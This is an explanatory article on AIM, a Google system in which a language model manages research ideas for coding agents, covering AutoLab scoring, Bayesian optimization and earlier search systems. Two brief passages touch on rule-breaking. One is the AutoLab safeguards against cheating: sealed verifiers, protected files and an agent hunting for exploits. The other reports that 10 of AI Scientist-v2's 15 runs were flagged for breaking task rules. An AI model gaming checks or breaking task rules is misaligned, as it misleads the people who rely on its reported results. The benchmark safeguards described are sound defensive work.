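# AIM: Google's system for managing ideas in automated research

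## What AIM is and how its tasks are scored

AIM (Agentic Idea Manager) is a software system for automated research. A language model keeps a collection of research ideas, decides which ones to test, and passes those to coding agents, which write and run the experiments. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and eight colleagues at Google Cloud AI Research and the University of Wisconsin–Madison presented the system in *AIM*, a preprint dated 29 September 2026. Hyeong Kyu Choi is the first author, and Jinsung Yoon and Tomas Pfister are the last two.

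Some automated research systems read the literature, run experiments and write a paper. Choi and colleagues study only the middle stage, which they call discovery, where a system tries to get the best result it can on a task with a measurable result and a limited number of experiments. A typical task is to make a slow program faster without changing its answers.

### The research loop

An agent works on such a task in a loop. It proposes a change, writes the program, runs it, and uses the score to decide what to propose next.

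One of AIM's ten tasks, Flash Attention, is to speed up a program that computes attention, the operation in which a language model compares every item in a text with every other. For 4,096 items, the full table of comparisons has nearly 17 million entries, and the starting program writes the whole table into memory (about 128 megabytes) before using any of it. One proposal could be to work through the table in small tiles that fit into the processor's fast cache. The agent would write the tiled version, run it, and might find that the time drops from 750 milliseconds to, say, 120. In the next round, it might try larger tiles, or keep the tiles as they are and speed up the many exponentials the calculation also needs.

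In AIM, an *idea* is a short structured text with a title, a hypothesis (for example, "Tiles of 64 by 64 will make better use of the cache") and an experiment plan. A *solution* is a runnable program. The *solver* is the coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands. It turns an idea into a solution and then keeps refining that solution. The *verifier* is a fixed program that checks whether a solution is correct and gives it a score, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how interesting the idea was.

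An *execution* is one run of a solution against the task's evaluator. Each task has a *budget* that limits both executions and time, and AIM must stop when it reaches either limit. The budget is 300 executions and six hours for tasks about making ordinary processor code faster, 60 executions and 24 hours for tasks that involve training a model, and 60 executions and 12 hours for tasks for graphics processors. Failed attempts count, and a solver usually needs several executions to get one idea working well, so AIM can test far fewer than 300 ideas in 300 executions. When each execution involves training a model, the time limit can matter more than the execution limit. For example, one task allows four hours of training per execution, so only six full-length trainings fit one after another into 24 hours.

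The goal is to choose ideas so that the best single score comes out as high as possible without overspending. In symbols:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\;\Big[\max_{1\le i\le n} y(x_i)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i)\le N$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the ideas the system tests, $y(x_i)$ is the score of the solution the solver made from $x_i$, $c(x_i)$ is the amount of the budget used to test $x_i$, and $N$ is the total budget.

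Only the best score counts in this formula, so a test that goes badly uses up executions but doesn't lower the final result. This makes risky tests more attractive than they would be if the average counted. Because $y(x_i)$ is the score of a program, a good idea in clumsy code can score below a mediocre idea in careful code, and whether the idea or the code was responsible can't be determined from the score alone.

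### Choosing what to test next

Suppose a run has tested five ideas about tiling, which scored between 55 and 60, and one idea about exponentials, which scored 40. *Exploiting* means building on what has scored best, here by testing a sixth idea about tiling, which will probably score near 60 and may score slightly higher. *Exploring* means trying what has been tested little, here a second idea about exponentials. It will probably score worse than the tiling idea, but one test is weak evidence about a whole direction, and some idea about exponentials could score 80. Any search with a limited number of tests has to divide them between exploiting and exploring, and a system that always does only one of these will do badly on some tasks.

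The problem is much older than language models. Engineers often use Bayesian optimization to tune a machine or a statistical model when each trial takes a lot of time or money. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes it as one of the most efficient approaches in terms of the number of trials needed. The method has two parts, and AIM follows the general outline of both.

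The first part is a *surrogate model*, which predicts the result of an experiment and is much easier to run than the experiment itself. After each real trial, the method updates the surrogate, which then gives an estimate for every untried setting. The usual choice, as *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) sets out, is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a distribution of possible values at each point. In practice, it gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and a measure of uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ for each untested setting. The uncertainty is small near settings with known results and grows with distance from them.

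The second part chooses. An *acquisition function* turns the surrogate's predictions into one number per candidate, and the candidate with the highest number gets the next real trial. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), a review of methods for tuning machine-learning systems, describes this number as a trade-off: a candidate can earn its place because the surrogate predicts a good result (exploitation) or because the surrogate is very unsure about it (exploration). One common rule, the upper confidence bound, simply adds the two:

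$$\alpha(x)=\mu(x)+\kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how much weight the rule gives to uncertainty. Suppose the surrogate predicts 60 with an uncertainty of 2 for the next tiling idea, and 50 with an uncertainty of 10 for the next idea about exponentials. With $\kappa=2$, the rule gives tiling 64 and exponentials 70, so it picks exponentials. With $\kappa=0.5$, it gives them 61 and 55, so it picks tiling. Other acquisition functions weigh prediction and uncertainty differently, and *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) covers several of them.

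Bayesian optimization works most naturally when the candidates are numbers, such as a temperature or a learning rate, because nearby numbers tend to give similar results. Research ideas in plain language have no obvious distance from one another. AIM therefore keeps prediction and choice separate but uses a language model for both, which works by reading and writing text. AIM does not use a Gaussian process, and mathematical results about Bayesian optimization do not automatically apply to it.

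### The AutoLab tasks

AIM's scores come from AutoLab, a benchmark (a fixed collection of test tasks) that Xu, Huang and colleagues released in June 2026 with their paper *AUTOLAB*. It has 36 tasks: 15 in system optimization (speeding up ordinary processor code), 10 puzzles, 7 in model development, and 4 in CUDA, the programming platform for Nvidia's graphics processors. Senior researchers and engineers drew the tasks from problems in their own work, and at least two other experts reviewed each one.

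Every task has a *baseline* and a *reference*. The baseline is the starting program, which works but is deliberately poor (slow code, or a plain recipe for training a model). The reference is a much better solution by a human. The agent can read and edit the baseline but never sees the reference, which is used only to set the scale of the scores.

Choi and colleagues took five tasks from system optimization, two from model development and three from CUDA, and left out the puzzles. They say the ten tasks differ in how many distinct approaches could work and in how much depends on fine details of the code. The baseline and reference values below come from AutoLab.

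| Task | What the solution has to do | Baseline | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Attention | compute attention over 4,096 items, in C | 0.75 s | 0.10 s |
| Radix Sort | sort 50 million random whole numbers, in C | 4.5 s | 0.35 s |
| AES128 Ctr | encrypt 256 MiB of data with a standard cipher, in C | 3.0 s | 0.10 s |
| FFT Rust | split a signal of 32,768 values into its frequencies, in Rust | 10.0 s | 0.001 s |
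| Z-order Range Scan | count the points that fall inside many rectangles, in Rust | 2.0 s | 0.02 s |
| Moving MNIST World Model | train a model that predicts the next frames of short videos of moving digits | 14 dB | 20 dB |
| Data Select IFEval | pick up to 5,000 of 50,000 training examples so that a small language model follows instructions better | 38% correct | 48% correct |
| Huffman Canonical Decode | decompress 2,048 separate data streams on a graphics processor | 56 ms | 3.1 ms |
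| NTT Butterfly | apply a whole-number relative of the Fourier transform to 256 rows of 65,536 numbers | 110 ms | 1.28 ms |
| ICP Correspondence Step | find, for 200,000 points in space, the nearest of 500,000 others | 65 ms | 0.28 ms |

The decibel figures for the video task measure how closely the predicted frames match the real ones, and higher is better.

While working, an agent can run a local evaluation script to check whether its program is correct and how well it performs. The final score comes from a sealed verifier that uses test inputs the agent has not seen, so memorising the practice answers does not help. Any change to certain files results in a score of zero. While building the benchmark, Xu and colleagues also had a separate agent look for ways to cheat on each task, then repaired or removed the tasks where it found one.

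### From a running time to a score

On the eight tasks about speed, let $t_B$ be the running time of the baseline, $t_R$ that of the reference and $t$ that of the new solution. The score is

$$s=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log(t_B/t)}{\log(t_B/t_R)}$$

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. A solution that gives wrong answers, or is no faster than the baseline, gets 0. Multiplying by 100 turns the score into points, so a solution that exactly matches the reference earns 50.

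On Flash Attention, the baseline takes 750 milliseconds and the reference takes 100, which makes the reference 7.5 times as fast. A program that takes 50 milliseconds is 15 times as fast as the baseline. Its score is log 15 divided by log 7.5, then halved, which gives 0.67, or about 67 points. A program that takes 25 milliseconds scores 84 points. The score reaches its maximum of 100 at just over 13 milliseconds.

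Because the score is logarithmic, it depends on the ratio between times. On Flash Attention, going from 100 to 50 milliseconds earns about 17 points, the same as going from 750 to 375. That seems fair within one task, since later halvings tend to be harder. The effect across tasks is odd, because the points for doubling the speed depend on the gap between the baseline and the reference. On FFT Rust, the reference is 10,000 times as fast as the baseline, and a doubling earns less than 4 points. One point therefore represents a speed gain of about 4% on Flash Attention and about 20% on FFT Rust.

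A full score on FFT Rust is out of reach. It would require a program 10,000 times as fast as the reference, able to transform 32,768 values in a ten-millionth of a second, or about 500 clock cycles on a fast processor. Competent methods all score a little above 50 on this task, and small gaps between their scores can reflect real differences in speed. These calculations use AutoLab's published timings. For the system-optimization tasks, Choi and colleagues timed the baseline and the reference again on their own hardware, so the exact ratios in their experiments will differ somewhat.

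The two model-development tasks use a straight line. With $m_B$, $m_R$ and $m$ for the quality of the baseline, the reference and the new solution,

$$s=\frac{m-m_B}{m_R-m_B}$$

again between 0 and 1. Here matching the reference earns the full 100 points, and beating it earns no more. On Data Select IFEval the scale runs from 38% to 48% of instructions followed correctly, so 43% is worth 50 points and each additional percentage point is worth ten.

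A score of 50 means matching the human reference on a speed task, but getting halfway to the goal on a model-development task. Choi and colleagues report a single average over the two model-development tasks and the three CUDA tasks, which mixes these scales. Raising accuracy on Data Select IFEval by one percentage point raises that average by two points, whereas a program for NTT Butterfly has to become about 2.4 times as fast to have the same effect.

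AIM's results also cannot be compared directly with those Xu and colleagues published for single agents, because the time limits differ. For example, AutoLab allows two hours for Flash Attention, while AIM had six.

Jiefeng Chen and Jinsung Yoon, two of the ten people behind AIM, also co-wrote AutoLab. They know its tasks well, and their team chose which ten of the 36 to report. The same scoring applied to AIM and its rivals on every task they shared, though several rivals have results for only some of the ten. The overlap in authorship does not by itself bias those comparisons, but it is a good reason to test AIM on tasks that nobody on its team helped build.

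## Earlier approaches: searching over programs, or over ideas by a fixed rule

Every system that searches with a limited number of experiments keeps some record of what it has tried and uses it to choose what to build on. Choi and colleagues sort earlier systems by what the record holds. In *solution-driven search*, it holds programs. The system picks one, has a language model change it, and scores the result. In *idea-driven search*, the record holds ideas described in words. The system picks one, and a solver turns it into a program.

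Solution-driven and idea-driven systems both score programs, but they compare different things when deciding what to do next. After ten experiments on Flash Attention, a solution-driven system has ten C programs with their running times, and it usually starts its next step from one of the fastest. An idea-driven system has a list of ideas, such as larger tiles or faster exponentials. Only some of them have scores, and the system can choose one that no program has implemented yet.

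### Trees of programs

The main argument for searching over programs is that only programs have scores. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat the whole task as an optimization problem. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible programs and $h(s)$ is the score of program $s$, the goal is to find

$$s^*=\arg\max_{s\in\mathcal{S}}h(s)$$

The score depends only on the program, not on how the system arrived at it, so a system can "directly evaluate and compare solutions", as Jiang and colleagues write. It also doesn't have to show the language model its full history. Many agents add each new result to one long conversation, which eventually outgrows what the model can read at once. AIDE instead gives the model one program to work on and a short summary of earlier attempts.

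AIDE keeps its programs in a tree, in which each revised program is a child of the one it came from. A hard-coded rule decides every step. AIDE first drafts several programs from scratch. After that, it either repairs a program that crashed or makes exactly one change to the best program so far, such as switching to a different training method. It then runs the new program, adds it to the tree with its score, and applies the rule again. In the settings that *ConflictGuide* (2026) gives for AIDE, the probability of a repair is one half, and at most three repairs can follow one another.

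Making one change at a time makes the results easy to interpret. If a program scores 55, and the same program with larger tiles scores 58, the difference comes from the larger tiles or from noise in the timing. But most of the work goes to whichever draft is ahead, so a draft with a better approach but slow code has little chance to catch up.

Jiang and colleagues first tested AIDE in early 2024, on 16 competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. It beat 51% of the human competitors on average, compared with 35% for H2O, a conventional tool that tunes models automatically. OpenAI then ran AIDE on MLE-bench, its collection of 75 Kaggle competitions. With GPT-4o, AIDE won a medal in 8.7% of them, while OpenHands, a general coding agent, won one in 4.4% with the same model. GPT-4o is now far out of date, but the comparison showed that the procedure around a model can matter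 a lot.

AIDE has a set of *operators*, the instructions the language model follows to draft, repair or improve a program, and a *search policy*, the rule that picks the program to work on. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) built AIRA, a system in which they could change either and hold the other fixed. They compared AIDE's greedy policy with an evolutionary one and with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method best known from programs that play Go.

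MCTS starts at the top of the tree and works its way down, choosing one branch at each fork. At the bottom, it applies an operator to make a new program, runs it, and updates the average score of every branch it came through. In the standard version, called UCT, it chooses the branch with the highest value of

$$U_j=\bar{y}_j+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_j}}$$

Here $\bar{y}_j$ is the average score in branch $j$, $n_j$ is the number of times the search has entered that branch, $N$ is the number of times it has reached the fork, and the constant $c$ sets how much it explores. This is an upper confidence bound, like the one in Bayesian optimization, but the uncertainty is computed from the number of visits. Suppose the search has entered branch A three times, with an average score of 0.8, and branch B once, with a score of 0.6. With $c=0.5$, the bound is about 1.14 for A and 1.19 for B, so the search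 enters B next, even though its only score is lower than A's average. If B keeps scoring poorly, the search will return to A.

On a smaller version of MLE-bench, the best combination of policy and operators raised the share of competitions in which AIRA won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that Toledo and colleagues gained very little from changing only the policy, to MCTS or evolution, and keeping AIDE's original operators. A rule for choosing the next program can't help much if the model writes poor changes to that program, and the same applies to rules for choosing ideas.

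### Evolving a population of programs

Evolutionary systems keep a population of programs rather than one tree. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the loop as an imitation of natural selection in which a language model "mutates" some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the results, and good ones become parents in turn. FunSearch, an early example that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, could evolve a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model.

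Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), works on whole files with hundreds of lines. In each round, it draws a parent program and a few others, called "inspirations", from its database and puts them all into a prompt with their scores. The language model replies with an edit that specifies which lines to find and what to replace them with. AlphaEvolve applies the edit to the parent, evaluates the new program, and stores it. To save time, a user can set up tests of increasing difficulty, so that AlphaEvolve doesn't run the harder tests on a program that fails an easy one.

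If AlphaEvolve always picked the best program as the parent, the population would soon consist of near-copies. Its database borrows from two older methods that prevent this. MAP-elites sorts programs into cells by features such as length and keeps the best program in each cell, so a short program competes only with other short ones. An island model keeps several populations that evolve mostly on their own. Both methods keep programs that are not currently the best but might lead to better ones.

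AlphaEvolve has the most impressive published results of the systems in this section. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, needed 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. The program behind its matrix results came from 15 successive mutations, which changed the optimizer, the starting values, the loss function and more. Probably no one could have written that combination down as one idea beforehand, which is good evidence for selecting programs directly by their scores.

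AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language models, whereas Choi and colleagues allow 60 or 300 executions. A method that works by accumulating small improvements may do much worse with so few executions. Novikov and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve works only where a program can do the scoring, a limit shared by every system here.

Two more evolutionary systems, AdaEvolve and EvoX, appeared in February 2026 from teams that shared many members. Both keep scored programs and write down lessons from past experiments to guide later changes, and AIM copies this use of lessons. AdaEvolve describes its method as adaptive "zeroth-order" optimization, meaning it uses only the scores and needs no formula for how a small change would affect them. Choi and colleagues stress that AdaEvolve keeps refining a persistent best program, so gains build on one another. EvoX adds what it calls meta-evolution,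 in which the search procedure evolves along with the programs.

### Searching over ideas

The AI Scientist (2024), the first system to automate the whole path from idea to paper, came up with a batch of ideas at the start and worked on each separately. A result for one idea had no effect on the others. Later systems feed results back into the search and differ mainly in how they store ideas and pick the next one.

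In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that "failed attempts often contain information that should guide later search". In a tree of programs, a failed program is mostly a dead end, whereas a sentence such as "the exponentials are no longer the bottleneck once the tiles fit in the cache" applies to many programs not yet written. Choi and colleagues add that ideas in words are easier to compare and make the search easier for a person to follow.

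**AI Scientist-v2**, from April 2025, uses a tree search. Each run has four stages, including a preliminary investigation, the tuning of settings, and ablations (experiments that remove one component to see how much it contributed). Within each stage, the system extends the most promising node, and a language model keeps a journal of the results. Choi and colleagues list the method as MCTS, but *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) and an earlier paper by several of AIM's authors call it best-first search. The difference matters because plain best-first search gives no bonus to rarely visited branches. AI Scientist-v2 has produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop.

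**DeepScientist** keeps a list of ideas and picks from it with an upper confidence bound, which has the same general form, $\mu+\kappa\sigma$, as in Bayesian optimization. An untested idea has no score, so the prediction $\mu$ and the uncertainty $\sigma$ must come from a judgement of its text or from the results of similar ideas.

Suppose the list has three ideas and $\kappa=1$. Using larger tiles has a predicted score of 66 and an uncertainty of 3, for a total of 69. One way to speed up the exponentials has 58 and 14, for a total of 72, and another has 57 and 13, for a total of 70. The rule picks the first exponentials idea, but the program scores only 45. The system then lowers its prediction and uncertainty for the other exponentials idea, perhaps to 50 and 8. That idea's total falls to 58, so the rule picks larger tiles next. It has moved from exploring to exploiting without any change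 in $\kappa$. But if the program scored 45 because of clumsy code, the system has wrongly marked down a good direction.

**Arbor**, the system that Jin and colleagues built, keeps a tree of hypotheses. Nodes near the top stand for broad directions, and those further down for specific changes. Each node holds a hypothesis, the lesson drawn from testing it, and a link to the program with its score. A language model in the role of coordinator runs the following cycle:

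1. It reads the current state of the tree.
2. It adds new hypotheses below a node of its choice.
3. It selects which untested hypotheses to try.
4. It sends each one to an executor, a separate agent that writes and runs the program.
5. It records the results and passes the lessons up to the broader directions above.
6. It drops directions that have failed, and tests the best new program on data that played no part in the search. The program replaces the current best only if it also wins there.

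An executor may fix its own code but must not change its hypothesis. Jin and colleagues write that otherwise "the returned score would no longer be evidence about the assigned node".

Arbor doesn't really belong with the systems that use a fixed rule, because although its tree has a fixed form, its coordinator chooses the next experiment without a formula. The coordinator weighs how promising a hypothesis looks against how much could be learned if it failed.

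Arbor had the best final result on each of six AI research tasks, ahead of the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. One task was to improve a program that answers difficult questions by browsing the web. Arbor raised the program's accuracy from 45% to 68%, while Claude Code, with the same language model and time limit, reached 53%. Some of Arbor's other leads are small, such as its lead over Codex of two tasks out of 53 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Arbor also decides which programs to keep using the same held-out test that produces its final score, so repeated checks could lead it to keep a program that was merely lucky. With 300 browsing questions, though, luck is unlikely to explain a lead of 14 points.

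**ScientistOne** (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses a beam, keeping a fixed number of the best candidates after each round and dropping the rest. It comes from Google, and seven of AIM's ten authors also worked on it. A language model proposes ideas and scores them for novelty and feasibility. In the basic setup, the five best ideas go to five solvers, each of which can evaluate up to four versions of its program. The system then keeps the top two branches and fills the other three places with new ideas that build on them. Five rounds produce 25 branches and up to 100 evaluations.

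Meng and colleagues also varied the number of branches and the number of versions per branch. On a task about scheduling database transactions, using 20 branches per round instead of five raised the score from 3,636 to 4,255. They conclude that adding branches is the most efficient way to scale up on tasks with many possible strategies. But five branches with eight versions each scored 4,348 with at most 200 evaluations, while the 20 branches could use up to 400. These were single runs, and the basic setup varied between 3,636 and 3,906 from run to run. Both more ideas and more work per idea helped on this task, but it is unclear which helped more.

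### What each side has against the other

Choi and colleagues mainly criticize program search because it can confuse the value of a direction with how well one program is engineered. Suppose the only program that computes exponentials with less computation also reads memory in a bad order and scores 40. A system that always builds on high-scoring programs will abandon both that program and the direction. An idea-driven system can keep the idea and have it coded again, but it still needs some sign that the code was at fault.

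Idea search often has to choose among ideas that nobody has tested, whereas program search chooses among programs it has already scored. Since each test can take hours, idea search needs a good way to guess which ideas will work, and Choi and colleagues accept this as one of the central difficulties of their own approach. The solver may also write a program that does something other than what the idea proposed, a risk that program search mostly avoids.

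Zou and colleagues compared six search agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. They gave each agent the same language model, the same simple code editor and 100 steps per task, and repeated everything three times. AI Scientist-v2 came first, with an average improvement of 0.193 on a common scale. Autoresearch, which keeps a change to its program only if the score goes up, got 0.192. AIDE and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, were in the middle, and AIRA and the original AI Scientist were at the bottom.

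Under Choi and colleagues' classification, each kind of search has one system at the top of this ranking and one at the bottom, so whether a system searched over programs or ideas predicted very little about how well it did. But the shared editor probably held back the idea-driven systems, because it makes only one call to the language model per edit and so gave them no strong solver to carry out their ideas.

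Meng and colleagues report results for several of the same systems on ADRS, a benchmark of five problems from computer systems research. Higher scores are better except on Cloudcast, where the score is a cost.

| System | Prism (placing models on processors) | Cloudcast (sending data between clouds) | EPLB (balancing load) | LLM-SQL (arranging tables for reuse) | TXN (scheduling transactions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
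| Human experts | 21.89 | 626.24 | 0.1265 | 0.692 | 2,725 |
| AdaEvolve | 26.26 | 637.10 | 0.1450 | 0.752 | 4,310 |
| EvoX | 26.26 | 623.69 | 0.1453 | 0.730 | 4,310 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 26.26 | 627.11 | 0.1270 | 0.732 | 4,184 |
| DeepScientist | 26.26 | 620.09 | 0.1284 | 0.731 | 4,286 |
| ScientistOne | 26.26 | 618.09 | 0.1287 | 0.730 | 3,636 |

The two evolutionary systems did best on load balancing and transactions, and AdaEvolve led on LLM-SQL. DeepScientist and ScientistOne found the cheapest ways to send data between clouds. All five systems tied on Prism. The comparison is rough because ScientistOne's results come from a single run, while the other systems' results are the best of three. Meng and colleagues flagged 10 of AI Scientist-v2's 15 runs for breaking the rules of the task. These results don't suggest that one kind of search is better on every task.

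The gap is much larger on the smaller version of MLE-bench, where Jin and colleagues list medals in 82% of competitions for Arbor and 45% for AIDE, both using Gemini 3 Flash. Part of the gap is unrelated to ideas, because AIDE produced a valid entry in only 77% of the competitions, while Arbor did so in all of them. But AIDE won medals with only about 59% of its valid entries, so Arbor was still clearly better. Arbor is also a newer system with more capable executors, so the result can't separate the benefit of its tree of hypotheses from that of better coding.

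### Is the division new?

Choi and colleagues present their division as "the first categorization of automated research, according to its primary unit of search". Others had categorized the field before. In May 2026, Zou and colleagues arranged systems by the shape of the search, from simple hill-climbing through trees to evolution, but this doesn't separate systems that search over programs from those that search over ideas. In June, Jin and colleagues came closer to that distinction. They wrote that recent systems "expand the object of search itself", named some that search over data or over the code that surrounds an agent, and contrasted these with Arbor's tree of hypotheses.

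Sorting systems by what they search over predates September 2026, but the pair of names and the list of which systems fall on each side seem to be new. The field has not settled on this division. A month later, *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) instead distinguished systems that put a language model inside a fixed evolutionary loop from those that let coding agents control more of the experiments.

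The distinction is also unclear in practice. AIDE's model writes a short plan before each new draft. AIRA's model is prompted for an "Idea to implement" before the code, as shown in the prompt reproduced in *DrugSAGE* (2026), and AlphaEvolve's example prompt includes a request for a new idea to improve the program. All three systems produce ideas, but they choose what to build on based on programs and their scores.

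Several systems on Choi and colleagues' idea-driven list also depend heavily on code. AI Scientist-v2's nodes contain programs with scores, and Choi and colleagues describe MARS as searching over both ideas and solutions. In Arbor, every executor starts from the best program so far. A hypothesis about exponentials will score higher if someone has already fixed the tiles, so its score reflects both the worth of the idea and the quality of the code underneath. AIM is also a hybrid, as Choi and colleagues say, because each solver refines its program over many executions before the system judges the idea.

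*AgentDiscover* (2026), which stores ideas and programs in one database, raises an objection that applies to both kinds of search. These systems are supposed to improve on human designs, but humans design the search procedure in advance and the language model can only propose the next candidate. *AgentDiscover* instead lets a coding agent decide what to revisit or abandon and change its strategy during the run. Arbor's coordinator already makes many such decisions about hypotheses, but Choi and colleagues criticize it for doing so "without explicit estimates" of how promising each idea is.

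## AIM's approach: a language model manages the ideas

Arbor's coordinator picks its experiments without a formula, but it works inside a tree that keeps the same form for the whole run. Choi and colleagues think a language model should run the search without any fixed list, tree or formula, because it can regroup the ideas and choose among them again whenever new results arrive. They want idea management to be "an autonomous, evidence-conditioned component of the research process".

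In a tree, each idea stays under the idea it came from. If one branch about tiling and another about exponentials both lead to the idea of processing 16 numbers at once, the tree holds the same research direction in two places, and a failure in one place has no effect on the other. A formula like DeepScientist's is also limited, because someone has to set the constant $\kappa$ before the run, when nobody knows how much exploration will help.

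AIM replaces each of these fixed parts with a call to a language model, which was Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main experiments. Each call uses a prompt template with its own rules and a required output format. Choi and colleagues published the templates, so readers can check which decisions the rules leave to the model.

### What AIM keeps between rounds

Before the first round, AIM gets ideas from the Ideator, a component of ScientistOne that proposes them based on the task description and a research brief. The brief is a set of background notes that Claude Code writes from the task description. A critic then drops ideas that are impractical or break the task's requirements, leaving about ten.

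From then on, AIM carries a search state from round to round:

$$S_t=(\mathcal{T},\,\mathcal{P}_t,\,\mathcal{D}_t,\,\mathcal{M}_t,\,\mathcal{C}_t,\,\mathcal{R}_t)$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the task description with its brief, and it never changes. $\mathcal{P}_t$ is the idea pool in round $t$, $\mathcal{D}_t$ holds the scores of the ideas tested so far, and $\mathcal{M}_t$ holds the lessons from those tests. $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the current grouping into clusters, and $\mathcal{R}_t$ is the current ranking. This search state consists of text and numbers and includes no programs. AIM saves the programs separately and returns the one with the best score as its final answer.

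The budget is divided up before the run starts. With $N$ executions in total and $B_{\text{tot}}$ branches, each branch gets

$$N_{\text{branch}}=\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B_{\text{tot}}}\right\rfloor$$

If a run has 300 executions and 25 branches, each branch gets 12. A branch is one solver working on one idea, so AIM tests at most 25 ideas in such a run, and each solver can run its program 12 times while improving it. AIM can't give a promising idea a larger share than a doubtful one. A promising idea gets more executions only if a refined version of it returns in a later round.

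### Resource Planner: how many ideas to test at once

The first step in each round is to set the number of branches. The first round always has five. From the second round on, the Resource Planner reads the scores so far, a summary of the clusters and the lessons. It returns a planned number of branches for every remaining round, with a short reason. These numbers must add up to exactly the number of branches left. The planner runs again at the start of the next round, so it can revise the plan for the rounds that remain.

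AIM could run 25 branches in three rounds of 5, 10 and 10, or in seven rounds of 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The three-round plan finishes sooner because the branches in a round run in parallel. But solvers can't use what others in the same round are finding, and AIM has only two chances to change direction, compared with six in the seven-round plan. In practice, the planner usually chose fewer than five branches per round, which means more rounds and more frequent feedback.

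Choi and colleagues give a range of three to ten branches after the first round. In the published prompt, ten is a hard limit but three is only a preference, and a plan with a single branch in some round would be valid.

### Organize: grouping the ideas

The Organize step sorts the whole idea pool into clusters, each representing one research direction. The model reads the task description, the previous round's clusters, and every idea's title, abstract, parents and any scores. It returns two to five clusters, each with a name of at most six words, a description of what its ideas have in common, and a reason for grouping them. Every idea must be in exactly one cluster, and the prompt forbids catch-all clusters.

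AIM rebuilds the clusters from the complete pool in every round, so ideas with different parents can end up together and ideas that started together can separate. In one Flash Attention run, a broad cluster about processing several numbers at once developed into narrower ones about register use, low-precision arithmetic and overlapping instructions. Eight themes appeared over the whole run, and AIM tested ideas from seven of them. A run on FFT Rust covered only four themes.

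The grouping also helps in judging untested ideas. If two ideas in a cluster have scored well, a third that works in a similar way looks more promising than it would from its text alone.

The weakness is that the amount of evidence for a direction depends on where the model draws cluster boundaries, whereas in Monte Carlo tree search the number of visits to a branch is a count that relabelling can't change. In AIM, a small cluster with no tested ideas looks unexplored even if very similar ideas in the neighbouring cluster have already failed. Later steps send some solvers to clusters with few tests, so a badly drawn boundary can waste part of the budget.

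### Estimate: ranking clusters and ideas

In the Estimate step, the model ranks the clusters and then the untested ideas within each cluster, with 1 as the most promising. Ties are allowed, and the next rank follows without a gap, so 1, 2, 2, 3 is valid but 1, 2, 2, 4 is not. Choi and colleagues chose ranks because the model can judge that one idea looks better than another without predicting an exact score, such as 71.

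Under the prompt's guidance, the model should rank a cluster near the top if its best score is high. A cluster with many tests and only poor scores counts as exhausted and should rank near the bottom. If a cluster has no tests, the model judges how well its theme addresses the task's known bottlenecks. For single ideas, the model should favour a specific, testable mechanism and mark down ideas that repeat what is already in the pool.

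AIM's model gives each cluster only a rank, while the surrogate in Bayesian optimization also gives a measure of uncertainty. A cluster may rank third because its results were mediocre in ten tests, or because it hasn't been tested and its theme sounds mediocre. Only the untested cluster is worth exploring, but the rank is the same in both cases, so the next step has to use the number of tests in each cluster to tell them apart.

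It is also unclear what information the model receives when it ranks. Choi and colleagues write that Estimate takes lessons from earlier experiments into account. But according to their published prompt for ranking clusters, the model receives each cluster's name, theme, number of ideas, number of tests, mean score and best score, and "Nothing more". Yet in a run on Data Select IFEval, the model ranked a cluster low and cited "lessons explicitly warning against the generative probing approaches" in that cluster. The runs probably used a fuller prompt than the published one. If so, anyone who rebuilt AIM from the published templates would get a ranking step with less information.

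### Dispatch: choosing what to test

The Dispatch step decides which ideas go to the solvers, so it is AIM's counterpart to an acquisition function. In a single call for the whole round, the model first reads the ranked clusters, all scores so far and the previous round's choices. It then assigns each branch a cluster and two "explore" or "exploit" labels, one for the cluster and one for the idea. A further call for each branch picks a specific idea that fits these labels. No two branches can take the same idea.

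| Cluster label | Idea label | What the branch tests |
|---|---|---|
| exploit | exploit | the most promising untested idea in a direction that has scored well |
| exploit | explore | a lower-ranked idea in that direction, preferably with a new mechanism |
| explore | exploit | the most promising idea in a direction with few tests |
| explore | explore | a lower-ranked idea in a direction with few tests |

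In the third round on Data Select IFEval, the leading cluster covered ways to choose training examples by their metadata, such as their source. Two branches went to this cluster. The branch with the idea label "exploit" took the top-ranked idea, which balanced the sources and lengths of the texts, and scored 11.9 points. The branch with the idea label "explore" took the fifth of six ideas, which ignored the source labels and grouped the examples by their wording. It scored 37.7, which tied the best result so far.

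AIM makes the model write the labels down because, as Choi and colleagues note, several studies have found that language models often fail to explore systematically. The prompt also defines a run as failing if the model puts everything into one cluster or labels every choice "exploit". This is a fixed rule about exploration too, although it is in words and doesn't set how much the model should explore.

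Under "exploit", the model should normally take the top-ranked idea, but it may use its judgement. On Radix Sort, two ideas tied for first place in their cluster. The model chose the one whose parent had the highest score in the run, and the result scored 66.1 points, a new best.

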